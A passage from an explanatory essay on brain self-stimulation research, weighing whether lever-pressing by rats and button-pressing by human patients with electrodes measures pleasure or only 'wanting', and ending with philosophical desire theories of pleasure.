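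Pressing can also level off because the reward itself stops growing. With electrodes in one small part of the forebrain, rats reached a rate of about 500 presses an hour at 10 microamperes and pressed no faster at 150. Olds proposed that the weaker current already reached all the reward cells in the area, so a stronger current only added neutral cells. At sites in the middle of the hypothalamus, a region low in the forebrain, pressing rose, fell and rose again as he increased the current, probably because the current spread into areas where stimulation is punishing. At these sites, the count combined the effects of reward and punishment.

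Pressing also depends on how active the rat is. Under the same conditions, rats pressed up to 10,000 times an hour for stimulation of the lateral hypothalamus and about 500 times for stimulation of the olfactory cortex. But hypothalamic stimulation usually came with more general activity, while olfactory cortex stimulation often made rats less active. Some of the twentyfold difference may therefore have come from how active the rats were.

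Drugs cause the same problem, since a drowsy rat may press less even if the reward is just as strong. Olds partly dealt with this by giving the tranquilliser chlorpromazine to rats with electrodes in different places. The drug greatly reduced pressing at sites towards the back of the hypothalamus, but had very little effect at sites towards the front. If it had simply made rats too sluggish to press, it should have reduced pressing at both.

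The length of the test also matters. One rat with an electrode in the septal area pressed the lever 1,000 times a day, whether it had the lever for one hour or all 24. Rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus kept up their rates until they were exhausted. The difference between the two sites is therefore much larger in a day-long test than in a one-hour test.

A rat will also work harder for stimulation if it has just received some for free. Shizgal describes a rat waiting behind a barrier in a runway with a lever at the far end. After a few free pulses, it tries to climb over the barrier, and when the barrier drops it races to the lever. If the experimenter disconnects the lever, this effect disappears after a few unrewarded runs, and the rat responds to the same free pulses by sniffing around, lying down and yawning. The effect is therefore more than general excitement.

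Free pulses can reverse a preference. In two experiments, thirsty rats chose between water and brain stimulation. They chose stimulation if they had received free pulses shortly before, and water if they had not. An observer using the choice heuristic would conclude that stimulation was more pleasant than water in the first case and less pleasant in the second. The free pulses may have changed how pleasant the next stimulation felt, or only how strongly the rats pursued it.

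This might also help explain why rats starved themselves. They could get strong stimulation continuously, so each dose may have increased their pursuit of the next. The same rats might have gone to the food first if they had entered the chamber hungry and had to wait after each stimulation.

### Varying the strength and the price

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by finding out which rewards a rat treats as equal, instead of how fast it presses for one of them. In one method, the rat moves freely between two levers that deliver stimulation at unpredictable times. One gives stronger stimulation, and the other gives it more often. According to the matching law, a rule from research on animal learning, the rat divides its time in proportion to what each lever provides:

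T₁ / T₂ = (I₁ × R₁) / (I₂ × R₂),

where T is the time it spends at a lever, R is how often the lever delivers stimulation, and I is the subjective intensity of the reward, meaning how much each delivery counts in the rat's choices. The experimenter sets R and measures T, so the ratio of the intensities is the only unknown:

I₁ / I₂ = (T₁ / T₂) × (R₂ / R₁).

Suppose lever 1 delivers strong stimulation 10 times an hour, lever 2 delivers weak stimulation 40 times an hour, and the rat spends equal time at each. Then I₁ / I₂ = 1 × (40 / 10) = 4, so the reward intensity of the strong stimulation is four times that of the weak. Both levers require the same movements, and the rat gains little by pressing faster because this doesn't make the next delivery come sooner. The psychologist Randy Gallistel and his students used this method to measure how reward grows with stimulation. Above the threshold,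 reward intensity rose steeply at first, then more slowly, and then levelled off.

The calculation assumes that rats follow the matching law exactly and that intensity and frequency multiply. Even if both assumptions are correct, the strong stimulation need not feel four times as good. The ratio of four describes the rat's choices, so it measures what Kahneman and colleagues call decision utility.

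Researchers can also vary how much work the rat must do for each stimulation, which can help explain why a rat presses more. Cocaine makes rats work harder for brain stimulation, and researchers had thought it did so by making the reward circuitry more sensitive. If so, a rat on cocaine should need fewer nerve impulses to get a reward of the same intensity.

Shizgal describes how Hernandez and colleagues tested this in 2010 by varying the strength of the stimulation and the work required to get it, then measuring how much the rats pressed. If cocaine increased sensitivity, weaker stimulation would be enough to produce a given reward. If it made the work seem less burdensome, the rats would work harder even for stimulation that was already as rewarding as it could be. Cocaine seemed either to make the work less burdensome or to amplify the signal at a later stage; the researchers found that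 it did not act mainly by increasing sensitivity. Someone who counted only presses might have concluded that cocaine made the stimulation more pleasant.

The number of presses required for each reward also affects comparisons between stimulation and food. If a rat can get food only by working for it in the test chamber, it works harder when food requires more presses, and so eats nearly as much as before. When brain stimulation requires more presses, the rat puts less of its effort into getting it. Whether food or stimulation gets more presses can therefore depend on how many presses the experimenter requires for each reward.

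None of these methods measures the total amount of pleasure. Making a burst of stimulation longer increases its effect on choice only up to a point, after which rats are indifferent between a long burst and a shorter one of the same strength. If the stimulation feels good for as long as it lasts, the longer burst contains more pleasure, yet the rat does not prefer it. Shizgal compares this with the colonoscopy patients, whose later ratings hardly depended on how long the examination had lasted. The rat's memory may follow the Peak-End rule, or it may depend only on the peak. Both rules predict the same choices for steady stimulation, because its peak and end are equally strong.

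### Counting nerve impulses

Rats seem to respond to a very simple feature of the stimulation. Each burst consists of many short pulses of current. A stronger current reaches more neurons, and a higher frequency makes each of them fire more often, because every pulse makes each neuron it reaches fire once. According to the counter model, which Gallistel and others developed, the strength of the reward depends only on the total number of firings within a fixed period. If N neurons each fire f times, the total is N × f. For example:

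100 neurons × 10 firings = 1,000 firings

20 neurons × 50 firings = 1,000 firings

The two bursts should be equally rewarding because each produces 1,000 firings, even though one uses five times as many neurons. Which neurons fire, and in what order, makes no difference. But doubling the total to 2,000 does not necessarily double the reward, because reward rises steeply with the number of firings and then levels off.

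The model helps to explain how such crude stimulation can act as a reward. An electrode makes thousands of neighbouring neurons fire in unison, which no food or drink would do. This would probably be meaningless noise if the brain needed a particular pattern of firing to recognise a reward, but if the brain only adds up the firings, the electrode can produce the same total as a natural reward.

But a total cannot show what kind of reward the animal has received. Shizgal compares this with seeing in dim light, when only one class of receptor in the eye is active. We can then tell light from dark but not red from green, because a single kind of signal can't convey both brightness and colour.

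### A signal that something is good

Shizgal and his colleague Kent Conover used this idea to explain what the stimulation does. In their view, an animal's brain processes a reward such as food in three ways at once. Perception identifies what the food is, where it is and how much there is. A timer records when or how often it is available. An evaluative system assesses how good the food is for the animal in its present state, so it values the same food more when the animal is hungry.

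They propose that the electrode injects a signal into the evaluative system. The timer can also register when the signal begins, but the perceptual system receives no interpretable input. The rat therefore learns that the lever delivers something valuable but cannot tell what it is.

Conover and Shizgal gave rats a choice between sugar water and stimulation of the lateral hypothalamus. When the stimulation was fairly weak, the rats chose sugar, although they had worked vigorously for the same stimulation when there was no sugar. When it was strong enough, they always chose stimulation. In another experiment, five of six rats preferred stimulation together with sugar to stimulation alone. The two rewards seem to compete and add up on a common scale, as expected if both contribute to one signal of value.

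Depriving rats of salt made salt water much more attractive but had no detectable effect on the value of stimulation. Filling the gut with sugar water made sugar much less attractive, and sometimes unpleasant enough for rats to avoid. It reduced the value of stimulation much less or not at all. These results suggest that the brain first adjusts the value of a taste according to hunger or salt deficiency, and that the electrode adds its signal at a later stage.

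Leonard Green and Howard Rachlin found that brain stimulation was about as good a substitute for either food or water as it was for stimulation from another lever. Dry food and water are poor substitutes for each other, since a thirsty rat gains little from dry food. The result also fits the idea that rats cannot identify what the stimulation is.

Not every electrode fits this description. Olds found that hunger increased pressing at some sites and testosterone increased it at others, and he suggested that food and sex had separate reward systems. At 10 microamperes, one rat pressed three times as much when hungry, but hunger made no difference at other currents. Shizgal acknowledges that the nature of the reward may vary between sites and even within a single site.

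### Whether the signal is a feeling

Shizgal then argues that a rat that works so hard for stimulation does not necessarily find it pleasant. To infer pleasure from what an animal does, we have to assume that only pleasure can produce the action. Shizgal thinks that assumption is implausible, because attention and conscious memory can handle only a few things at a time, and the brain must control far more than that.

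He borrows Kahneman and colleagues' idea of instant utility, how good or bad a moment is, and separates it into a signal to continue or stop the current activity and the feeling of pleasure or suffering. The signal can steer behaviour by itself, and it becomes a feeling only if it gains access to working memory, the small store of information currently in use. Attention controls this access. Strong signals usually get through, which is useful because intense pleasure or pain makes an animal concentrate on whatever is causing it, but they may not if the event is predictable and the action well practised. Weak signals may get through if the animal pays attention to them.

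Some evidence from drug users supports this separation. In a 1991 study, people addicted to heroin worked vigorously for low doses of morphine but rated them zero for both liking and monetary value. They rated salt water similarly but did not work for it. At higher doses of morphine, their ratings matched their behaviour. Shizgal would expect this pattern if weak signals can guide action unnoticed, though Berridge interprets the results differently.

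A rat that has pressed the same lever thousands of times, and gets the same stimulation each time, is performing a well-practised action with a predictable result. On Shizgal's account, the rat might then not feel even a strong signal, so the highest happy-button counts could come from rats that are no longer paying attention to the reward.

The account of awareness is also the most speculative part of the theory. If strong signals can go unfelt and weak ones can be felt, the account is compatible with almost any combination of behaviour and feeling. To test it, researchers would need to measure attention separately and then predict when pleasure should occur. Shizgal suggests recording from neurons involved in working memory and attention to see whether the signal reaches them. This would show where the signal goes, but we would still have to assume that a rat's working memory makes things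 conscious, as he thinks ours does, to treat the recordings as evidence of feeling.

### Eating more without more "liking"

A rival explanation from Berridge and his colleagues began with the discovery that stimulation can make a full animal eat. Olds found that rats usually pressed at very high rates to stimulate the hypothalamic sites where stimulation increased eating. This was puzzling if reward is the relief of hunger, because the rats were working for something that seemed to make them hungry. A natural explanation is that the stimulation makes food taste better.

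In 1991 Berridge and Elliot Valenstein tested this explanation by comparing how hypothalamic stimulation affected rats' eating and their taste reactivity, the facial and mouth movements that show "liking" or "disgust". If the stimulation made rats eat by making food more pleasant, it should also have increased their "liking" reactions to tastes. The rats ate, but their "liking" reactions did not increase. Shizgal reports that stimulation at sites where rats stimulate themselves may even weaken these reactions.

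Berridge and his colleagues concluded that the stimulation causes "wanting" without "liking". It makes nearby food more attractive, so the rat eats. If the box has a lever, the stimulation makes that attractive too, and the rat presses it. Each press brings more stimulation, which renews the attraction, so the rat could keep pressing for hours without enjoying any of it.

The experiment is good evidence against the idea that rats eat because the stimulation makes food taste better. It is weaker evidence that the stimulation is not pleasant in itself, because the rats were reacting to tastes and not to the current. The stimulation could be pleasant without improving the taste of food, just as someone can enjoy a concert without enjoying her drink more. The neuroscientist Roy Wise and others have disputed that the experiment separates "wanting" from "liking".

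Shizgal's theory could also fit the result. His experiments suggest that the electrode adds its signal after the brain has adjusted a taste's value according to how hungry the animal is. "Liking" reactions also change with hunger, so they may depend on the stage before the electrode's signal is added. If so, the electrode could add to the animal's overall sense of how good things are without changing its reaction to sugar.

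### What would decide between them

Both theories predict that rats will work hard for stimulation, cross a painful grid to get it, and prefer sugar with stimulation to stimulation alone, so these findings don't favour either theory. Their predictions differ more clearly about what happens while the current is on. If the stimulation produces a signal to continue, a rat should resist having it interrupted. If it mainly produces "wanting", the rat should pursue whatever attractive things are nearby, including food, and there is no particular reason to expect enjoyment.

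With carefully chosen electrode sites and currents, rats will start a long burst of stimulation and not press a second lever that would turn it off. If the experimenter interrupts the burst, they rush back to restart it. This fits Shizgal's theory well, but a rat that "wanted" more stimulation might do the same. Shizgal proposed measuring how large an alternative reward it would take to make a rat give up the stimulation at different moments during the burst. As far as he knew when he wrote, nobody had done this. The experiment would measure how strongly the rat wants to continue at each moment, but that may not be the same as pleasure.

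Free pulses of stimulation make the rat pursue more of it, which seems to favour "wanting". Shizgal instead argues that the pulses increase the rat's expectation of future reward. His yawning rat supports this explanation, because the pulses stopped having this effect once it no longer expected stimulation at the end of the runway. Berridge could reply that the lever no longer attracted the rat by then, so there was nothing for the pulses to make it want.

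Another theory is that the stimulation mimics the dopamine signal that an outcome was better than expected, so the rat keeps raising its estimate of the lever's value. The rat would not need to feel pleasure for this to happen. In its original form, the theory predicts that after enough training even weak stimulation would make the lever seem as valuable as possible, but experienced rats still choose stronger stimulation over weaker. Shizgal notes that the theory could still be right if the brain learns to expect the stimulation and cancels the signal, which would stop the learning before it reached its limit.

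### Which neurons carry the effect

Dopamine matters to this dispute because Berridge and his colleagues argue that it is necessary for "wanting" but not for "liking". If brain stimulation works entirely through dopamine, their experiments on dopamine and taste are strong evidence about what lever-pressing measures. Drugs that increase dopamine transmission do make rats work harder for stimulation, and drugs that decrease it make them work less.

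However, the electrode probably does not excite many dopamine neurons directly. Its best-known target is the medial forebrain bundle, a large tract of nerve fibres that runs through the hypothalamus. Experiments on the timing and strength of pulses suggest that the fibres responsible for the reward are easily excited and conduct quickly because they are insulated with myelin. Dopamine fibres are thin, lack this insulation and need much stronger currents. The usual explanation, known as the series-circuit hypothesis, was that the electrode excites the insulated fibres, which then excite the dopamine neurons that produce the reward.

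Optogenetics, which the shock-rod experiments also used to control neurons with light, seemed to confirm this. In 2011 Ilana Witten and colleagues showed that rats would work vigorously for light that activated only their dopamine neurons. The electrode had apparently activated the same neurons indirectly.

In *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry*, Pallikaras and Shizgal (2022) describe a newer experiment that challenges this explanation. Researchers varied the strength of both kinds of stimulation and the work required to get them, and gave rats a drug that prolongs the action of dopamine. The drug increased the rats' pursuit of both kinds, but in different ways that did not fit the predictions of the series circuit, in which electrical stimulation works only by exciting dopamine neurons. Pallikaras and Shizgal therefore favour a model in which the insulated fibres and the dopamine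 neurons carry separate reward signals that converge only later, before the rat acts.

If they are right, some of the effect of an electrode in the medial forebrain bundle may reach behaviour by a route other than dopamine, so showing that dopamine produces "wanting" without "liking" does not settle what the electrode does. The other route might produce pleasure, more "wanting" or an evaluation that the rat does not feel. The convergence model explains how hard rats work and would be equally compatible with any of these.

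Even "wanting" might feel like something. The neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp thought that rats stimulate themselves because it activates what he called the SEEKING system, which produces an eager anticipation of good things. He thought this emotion was separate from enjoying the things themselves. A rat at the lever might therefore feel excited without ever feeling satisfied, and it is hard to tell from its behaviour whether that excitement would be pleasant. Some people with electrodes at similar sites have described what they feel as pleasurable, although Kringelbach and Berridge dispute what those descriptions mean.

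## What people with electrodes did and reported

A person with an electrode in the brain can press a button to deliver current and also say how it feels, so researchers can compare the presses with the reports. This comparison is rough because only a few patients have had such a button, they had serious illnesses, and much of what they said survives only in their doctors' summaries.

### Heath's first patients

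In 1963 Heath's group at Tulane published two papers on self-stimulation in people. One, by Bishop, Elder and Heath in *Science*, described a 35-year-old man with schizophrenia. According to *When “altering brain function” becomes “mind control”* (Koivuniemi and Otto, 2014), the researchers implanted electrodes in eight structures in his brain, including the septal area, the amygdala and the head of the caudate, and labelled the electrodes "rewarding" or "aversive". They gave him a lever and a button that sent current through one electrode or another, and then varied the connections and the current.

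The experiment followed earlier ones on rats, cats, dogs, goats, monkeys and dolphins. It could show that a man's pressing, like a rat's, depends on which part of the brain receives the current, but it could not show whether he enjoyed the current.

Heath's other paper, *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man*, covers two patients and includes what they said about the stimulation. José Delgado, a physiologist who also put electrodes in patients' brains, summarises what appear to be the same two cases in *Physical Control of the Mind* (1969). In his account, the first patient was a man with narcolepsy, an illness that makes people fall asleep during the day. For 17 weeks he had a small stimulator that let him choose between several points in his brain and counted how often he chose each. He chose a point in the septal region most. He said the button for that point made him feel "good",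 as if he were building up to an orgasm, but he never reached one and often felt impatient and anxious. Pressing it also greatly relieved his narcolepsy.

This man had at least three possible reasons to press the button: he liked the feeling, he hoped for an orgasm, and pressing helped him stay awake. The count included presses made for any of these reasons. If he kept pressing partly because the orgasm never came, he might have pressed less often had the button given him one.

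The second patient had epilepsy. Delgado writes that he too enjoyed septal stimulation, pressed that button most and often had sexual thoughts when he did. By this account, both men pressed mostly for pleasure. Heath concluded that patients will press at a high rate for reasons other than pleasure. His conclusion deserves more weight than a secondhand summary, especially since he wasn't generally reluctant to talk about pleasure. *The Orgasmic Brain* quotes him saying, years later, that violent patients stopped having rage attacks when his team "stimulated their pleasure systems".

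### Patient B-19

Heath's best-known patient is a man he called B-19. *Septal stimulation for the initiation of heterosexual behavior in a homosexual male* (Moan and Heath, 1972) describes him as a 24-year-old with epilepsy who had been hospitalized repeatedly for suicidal depression. Heath put electrodes in several regions of B-19's brain and, for limited periods, gave him a device with buttons for stimulating them. B-19 soon concentrated on the septal area. In passages that appear in Scientific American's *Bizarre Brain-Implant Experiment Sought to “Cure” Homosexuality*, Heath writes that B-19 stimulated it 1,200 times in three hours on one occasion, 1,500 times on another and 900 times on a third. B-19 protested whenever the researchers took the device away.

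Heath also writes that B-19 reported "feelings of pleasure, alertness and warmth (good will)", along with sexual arousal and a compulsion to masturbate. Moan and Heath list pleasure, euphoria, relaxation, confidence and sexual motivation. They write that the euphoria became almost overwhelming and that they had to disconnect him despite his vigorous objections.

B-19's 1,500 presses come to just over eight a minute, which is near the bottom of Olds's scale for rats, though people usually cite them as a sign of extraordinary pleasure. The volunteer who gave himself hundreds of slightly painful shocks pressed almost five times as fast. These comparisons may be unfair, since B-19 had less reason to press quickly if each press gave him a longer burst of current. But in that case a count from one apparatus is little help in interpreting a count from another, and 1,500 presses is not an impressive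 number by itself.

### The woman with a thalamic electrode

In 1986 Portenoy and colleagues reported on a middle-aged woman who had an electrode on one side of her thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, to treat pain. She had a control box at home. At her worst she stimulated herself all day and neglected her family and hygiene.

Berridge and Kringelbach reproduce parts of the report in *Building a neuroscience of pleasure and well-being*. When her doctors stimulated the electrode in the clinic, she had erotic feelings, "often intermixed with an undercurrent of anxiety". She was extremely thirsty and drank a great deal, felt alternately hot and cold, and wanted more stimulation. She was strongly aroused but did not have an orgasm.

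The patient's description makes it hard to believe that the button gave her enormous pleasure, although an observer who saw only how she spent her days would probably conclude that it did. She may still have felt some pleasure, since people usually find erotic feelings at least partly pleasant. She may also have pressed for relief. If the current eased her pain, pressing was more pleasant for her than not pressing, in the same sense that the gentler of two dentists is more pleasant. Berridge and Kringelbach point out that relief from pain differs from positive pleasure, and Kringelbach has seen brain stimulation relieve chronic pain dramatically. An observer can't tell which of the two a patient is getting just by seeing her press a button thousands of times.

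### Wanting without much pleasure

Berridge and Kringelbach think that most so-called pleasure electrodes, in both people and rats, caused "wanting" and little or no pleasure. On their account, stimulation would make the button and any people nearby attractive to a patient, just as it makes the lever attractive to a rat. The patient might truthfully say that life suddenly seems more desirable and compelling without getting significant pleasure from the stimulation, or even clearly expecting any.

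They support this with three observations about B-19. Heath never quotes him saying that the stimulation felt nice. The stimulation aroused him without producing an orgasm. And it made him want more sex, never substituting for it, just as it made him want to press the button again.

The missing quotation is weak evidence, because Heath was summarising and did say that B-19 reported pleasure. To discount that report, we have to suppose that Heath supplied the word "pleasure" himself or that B-19 used it loosely. Either is possible, but Berridge and Kringelbach give no independent reason to believe either.

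The lack of orgasm is also weak evidence against pleasure, since arousal can be pleasant while it lasts and someone who enjoys it will usually want more. Berridge and Kringelbach are looking for a "pleasure sensation", but a pleasant mood is a form of pleasure too, and warmth, confidence and goodwill sound more like that.

Still, their reading explains the combination of symptoms better than the popular one does. B-19 and Portenoy's patient were restless, and the stimulation gave them further cravings, for sex in his case and for water in hers. If the current had been giving them intense pleasure, we might expect them to have been content with it. Heath's narcoleptic patient was impatient and anxious. The popular reading doesn't particularly explain the thirst. Rats that get free stimulation also often eat, drink or mate.

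B-19 probably wanted the stimulation strongly and found it pleasant, but nobody can now determine how pleasant. His doctors could have found out by asking him after each stimulation how good he felt and, separately, how much he wanted another. They would also have needed to mix in presses that delivered no current, without telling him.

### Patients who said it felt good

Other patients described pleasure more plainly. In one group of 65 people with schizophrenia or Parkinson's disease, researchers stimulated 643 points, mainly in the front part of the brain. Delgado gives the results:

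| Response to stimulation | Number of points | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Relaxed, at ease, a feeling of well-being, or slightly sleepy | 360 | 56% |
| Clearly in a good mood, often smiling, slightly euphoric | 31 | 5% |
| Euphoric beyond normal limits, laughing aloud, wanting more | 8 | 1% |
| Enjoyment, then complete satisfaction | 3 | under 1% |
| Sometimes pleasant, sometimes unpleasant | 38 | 6% |
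| Unpleasant, such as anxiety, sadness or fear | about 200 | 31% |

Clear enjoyment was rare, occurring at about one point in fifteen. At those points the patients often wanted more stimulation, as the choice heuristic predicts. The exceptions were the three points that gave complete satisfaction, where the patients enjoyed the stimulation and then didn't want any more for a while. With a button, they would presumably have pressed it once or twice and stopped, so a happy-button measurement would have ranked what may have been the most pleasant points in the study near the bottom. Three points are very few, and "orgasm" was the researchers' own interpretation of these responses. But the result makes sense, because ordinary pleasures such as food and sex also tend to end in satisfaction.

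Delgado describes three of his own patients, all with epilepsy. When he stimulated a point in a 36-year-old woman's right temporal lobe, she felt a pleasant tingling down the left side of her body, giggled and said she enjoyed it "very much". A 30-year-old woman felt pleasantly relaxed when he stimulated her amygdala. Both women became unusually affectionate towards their therapists, though one had only just met hers. An 11-year-old boy, who had been silent for five minutes, said after one stimulation that the interviewer could keep him there longer "when you give me these; I like those".

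The boy's case is the best controlled of the three. The researchers stimulated several points in an order fixed in advance, while an interviewer who was friendly throughout mostly waited for the boy to speak. After eight of the 16 stimulations of one point, he said emphatically that he felt good. He made no such remark during 22 minutes in which they stimulated other points. If he had only been trying to please the interviewer, his remarks should not have depended on which point they stimulated.

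A patient of Delgado's colleagues responded similarly to stimulation of the caudate, according to a passage that Koivuniemi and Otto quote. He was normally reserved and worried about his epilepsy. Within 30 seconds of the stimulation he was talking more than twice as much, and he then joked and sang loudly, tapping along with his right hand. The euphoria lasted about ten minutes. It came back in each of three sessions, but never when the researchers stimulated other areas.

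Heath's septal patients also seemed to feel better. *Brain Stimulation to Treat Mental Illness and Enhance Human Learning* (Mancini, 1986) quotes Heath's observation that expressions of anguish and despair "changed precipitously to expressions of optimism". More "wanting" could perhaps explain the optimism, since optimism is an attitude to the future, but it is less clear how it could explain the disappearance of anguish.

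### Two veterans who didn't know the settings

The most detailed recent descriptions come from two combat veterans with severe post-traumatic stress disorder. *Acute Effects and the Dreamy State Evoked by Deep Brain Electrical Stimulation* (Lai, Langevin and colleagues, 2020) reports what they said a month after surgeons implanted electrodes in the amygdala and neighbouring hippocampus on both sides of the brain. The researchers stimulated one contact at a time, raising the voltage in steps from 0 to 5 volts. The men described whatever they felt, and did not know the settings unless they reacted badly. Two epilepsy specialists later watched the recordings separately and classified the responses, and the researchers counted only those on which the two agreed.

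During 3-volt stimulation of his right amygdala, the first man laughed and said he "could do this all day". He felt as if he were floating over places he remembered from childhood, though he knew all along that he was in a hospital bed. During 2-volt stimulation of his left amygdala, the second man said, "I feel some euphoria". He felt "practically normal" and happier than at any point earlier in the session. At other settings, he had a "genuinely good feeling" and thought he might cry from happiness.

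These reports are hard to explain as "wanting" mistaken for pleasure. The second man was not longing for anything when he felt practically normal. But the first man, while seeing a green landscape he found beautiful, said, "I want to go there so bad", which expresses longing at least as much as enjoyment.

Most of the good feelings came at 2 or 3 volts, and most responses at 4 or 5 volts were unpleasant. When the upper part of the second man's right amygdala was stimulated at 4 volts, he felt anxious and wanted to punch something. At 5 volts he slammed his fists into the bed. This also makes suggestion an unlikely explanation, because a patient saying what he thought his doctors hoped to hear probably wouldn't do that.

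Lai and colleagues' results are relevant to the rats that kept returning to an electrified rod, because it was unclear whether exciting the central nucleus of the amygdala felt good to them. Stimulating the same nucleus generally made the second veteran feel good except at higher voltages, whereas the first generally found stimulation on the right side unpleasant except at 2 volts. Two men's reports can't establish what a rat feels, and an electrode excites cells less selectively than the light used on the rats. But the second man's good feelings seem to make it less safe to assume that stimulating this nucleus produces no pleasure.

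Neither veteran had a button, and neither did Delgado's patients while he was recording what they said. So although we have fairly good evidence that brain stimulation can feel pleasant, most of it doesn't come from people who pressed a button thousands of times. One possible exception is a case of self-stimulation in Parkinson's disease that Morgan and colleagues published in 2006. *The Neuroscience of Pleasure*, an online essay that otherwise follows Berridge and Kringelbach's reading, lists it as a case where the stimulation did produce liking.

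### Laughter and mania

Outward signs of happiness can also mislead. Berridge and Kringelbach describe a man with Parkinson's disease who burst into laughter when doctors stimulated his subthalamic nucleus, which helps control movement. At first he found it amusing, and several of the doctors laughed too. As the stimulation continued, the laughter became annoying and uncomfortable, and he eventually asked them to stop. Someone who saw only the first few minutes, or watched the whole session without sound, would have thought he was enjoying himself.

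A woman with an electrode in the same area became manic. She slept three or four hours a night, bought clothes without restraint, fell in love with two neurologists and tried to kiss people. She was also tense and hostile, and believed that her sons were plotting to take her money. We would expect her new loves and purchases if the current made everything around her more attractive. She may also have felt pleasure, since people in a manic state can feel wonderful at some moments and terrible at others.

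Both patients changed during the stimulation, so asking them only once, at the start or end, would have missed much of how it felt.

### Stimulation for depression

Delgado mentions psychiatric patients who used portable stimulators to treat their own depression, apparently with success. Doctors now usually program the current in advance, and many patients have no control over it. So modern trials rarely count button presses, but they do test whether stimulation makes unhappy people feel better.

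Researchers have tried stimulating at least 11 brain targets to treat depression that other treatments have not relieved. One is the medial forebrain bundle, the tract where rats press so vigorously for stimulation. Pallikaras and Shizgal report that in several studies a substantial proportion of patients with electrodes there improved quickly and stayed better. Some relapsed soon after the stimulation stopped and recovered when it resumed.

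Depression can involve several problems, all called anhedonia, a word that originally meant a loss of pleasure. A patient may enjoy things less when she has them, she may still enjoy them but be unwilling to make an effort to get them, or she may have trouble learning what is rewarding and choosing accordingly. So the current does not necessarily make these patients happy in the way that Olds's rats seemed to be.

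Depressed patients often expect little pleasure from activities and struggle to make the effort to do them, but they don't reliably rate sugar solutions as less pleasant than other people do. If this is true of other pleasures, someone with depression might stay at home because she expects little from the evening and can't face getting ready, even though she would enjoy seeing her friends. A current that made her willing to go out could improve her mood without being pleasant itself, because she would be seeing her friends again. Behavioural activation, a talking therapy that helps patients take up rewarding activities, relieves depression.

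Sugar is a narrow test, however, because someone may taste sweetness normally and still get no pleasure from a conversation with her daughter. Pallikaras and Shizgal ask which of the three problems the stimulation changes, and suggest testing patients' behaviour before it begins and during pauses in treatment. Until someone does this, a better score on a depression scale can't show whether the patient feels more pleasure, pursues it more, or both.

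Brain stimulation sometimes changes motivation without bringing the relief doctors intended. Koivuniemi and Otto cite a man who had an electrode in the nucleus accumbens to treat anxiety. His anxiety did not improve, but he became much less dependent on alcohol. A woman who received stimulation in an area at the front of the brain continued to have relapses of depression, but her symptoms of anorexia disappeared. Each is a single case, and the man may have stopped enjoying alcohol or only stopped craving it.

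Controlled trials have been less encouraging than the early studies. In a sham-controlled trial, every patient has the electrodes but some receive no current for a time. When Pallikaras and Shizgal reviewed the field in 2022, long randomised trials had not shown clear differences between real and sham stimulation of the medial forebrain bundle or other targets. Researchers disagree about whether the stimulation does less than the early studies suggested or the trials failed to detect a real benefit.

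The trials also give reason for caution about the older reports. A patient who has had brain surgery, sees doctors often and hopes to recover may feel better whether or not the current is on. If such improvement can hide or mimic an effect of stimulation in a randomised trial lasting months, it could also have influenced what a patient told Heath in an afternoon.

### How far to trust the Tulane reports

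Suggestion is a particular problem in B-19's case. He knew when he was pressing, he depended on the people asking the questions, and they had a result in mind. Moan and Heath also describe his pleasure as "subjectively reported and behaviorally observed", so we can't separate what he said from what they thought they saw. The veterans' reports are more trustworthy because Lai and colleagues quoted many of them directly and the men mostly didn't know the settings.

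The patients' serious illnesses make their reports harder to generalise. An hour without misery might feel euphoric to a man with suicidal depression, while the same current might do little for someone already content. Heath's patients therefore can't tell us how pleasant septal stimulation would be for a healthy person, and surgeons have no acceptable way of finding out.

Moan and Heath wanted to change B-19's sexual orientation. They used the arousal from the stimulation to start heterosexual behaviour, and presented this as a promising way to treat psychological disorders. They were treating his homosexuality as an illness, which it was not. B-19 was in police custody for possessing marijuana when he agreed to take part, so it is doubtful how freely he could have refused.

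Koivuniemi and Otto call the experiment by Bishop, Elder and Heath a clear example of mind control, which they define as deliberately changing someone's behaviour through brain stimulation without consent. In their published paper, Bishop, Elder and Heath call the man "clearly nonnormal" and do not report that he agreed to the experiment or understood its purpose. Koivuniemi and Otto think the researchers acted out of curiosity, not malice, but do not regard that as an excuse. They make the same criticism of the caudate experiment. The first burst of singing was an accident, but the researchers produced it again in two more sessions, with no record that the patient wanted them to.

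## Could pleasure simply be what we choose to continue?

The doubts about B-19 rest on the assumption that someone can press a button eagerly without enjoying what it does. A defender of the happy button can deny this by claiming that an experience is pleasant simply because the person having it wants to have it, or wants it to go on. If so, a man who presses 1,500 times and protests when his doctors take the button away must be getting pleasure, however he or they describe it, because his wanting more is what makes the experience pleasant.

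This defence depends on the motivational theory of pleasure, which many philosophers accept for reasons unrelated to electrodes. In *Why representationalists can't be desire theorists (and vice versa)*, Kinakin describes one version as arguably the most popular view of what makes sensory experiences feel good.

Heathwood (2007), in *The reduction of sensory pleasure to desire*, gives two reasons to accept that a sensation is pleasant because the person wants to be feeling it. First, the theory doesn't require pleasant experiences to have a sensation in common, and they don't seem to. Examples are the feel of a massage, the warmth of the sun, the taste of a freshly opened beer and the smell of baking bread. Second, the theory explains why pleasant and unpleasant are opposites. Sensations can differ without being opposites, like middle C on a piano and F sharp on a banjo, but wanting to feel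 something and wanting not to feel it clearly are opposites.

### What the person has to want

On the simplest version of this theory, a person is having pleasure if and only if, and because, she is disposed to try to continue some state of affairs. Pallies and Dietz, who state this version in *The Dilemma for Attitude Theories of Pleasure*, call it simplistic and don't think anyone holds it. Gilbert Ryle came fairly close in the mid-twentieth century. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he denied that pleasure is an episode in consciousness. He thought that, in one central sense, enjoying an activity is doing it attentively, from an inclination that nothing opposes. By that standard, a rat absorbed in pressing a lever enjoys pressing it.

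Richard Brandt, whom Heathwood quotes, proposed in 1979 that an experience is pleasant if it makes "the person want its continuation". On this definition, the experience must cause a desire for the experience itself, not for whatever produces it. Derek Parfit thought that we want every pleasure while we are having it, and that a pleasure is greater the more we want it. If he is right, measuring how much someone wants an experience also measures how pleasant it is, as a happy-button measurement requires.

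Heathwood counts only intrinsic desires, which are desires for something for its own sake, because a simpler version that counted every desire for a sensation would class some painful sensations as pleasant. Someone who cleans a cut with rubbing alcohol may want to feel the sting because it shows that the alcohol is working, but the sting still hurts. By contrast, a man may walk into a pub to order a beer and order the beer to taste it. If he has no further reason for wanting the taste, his desire for it is intrinsic.

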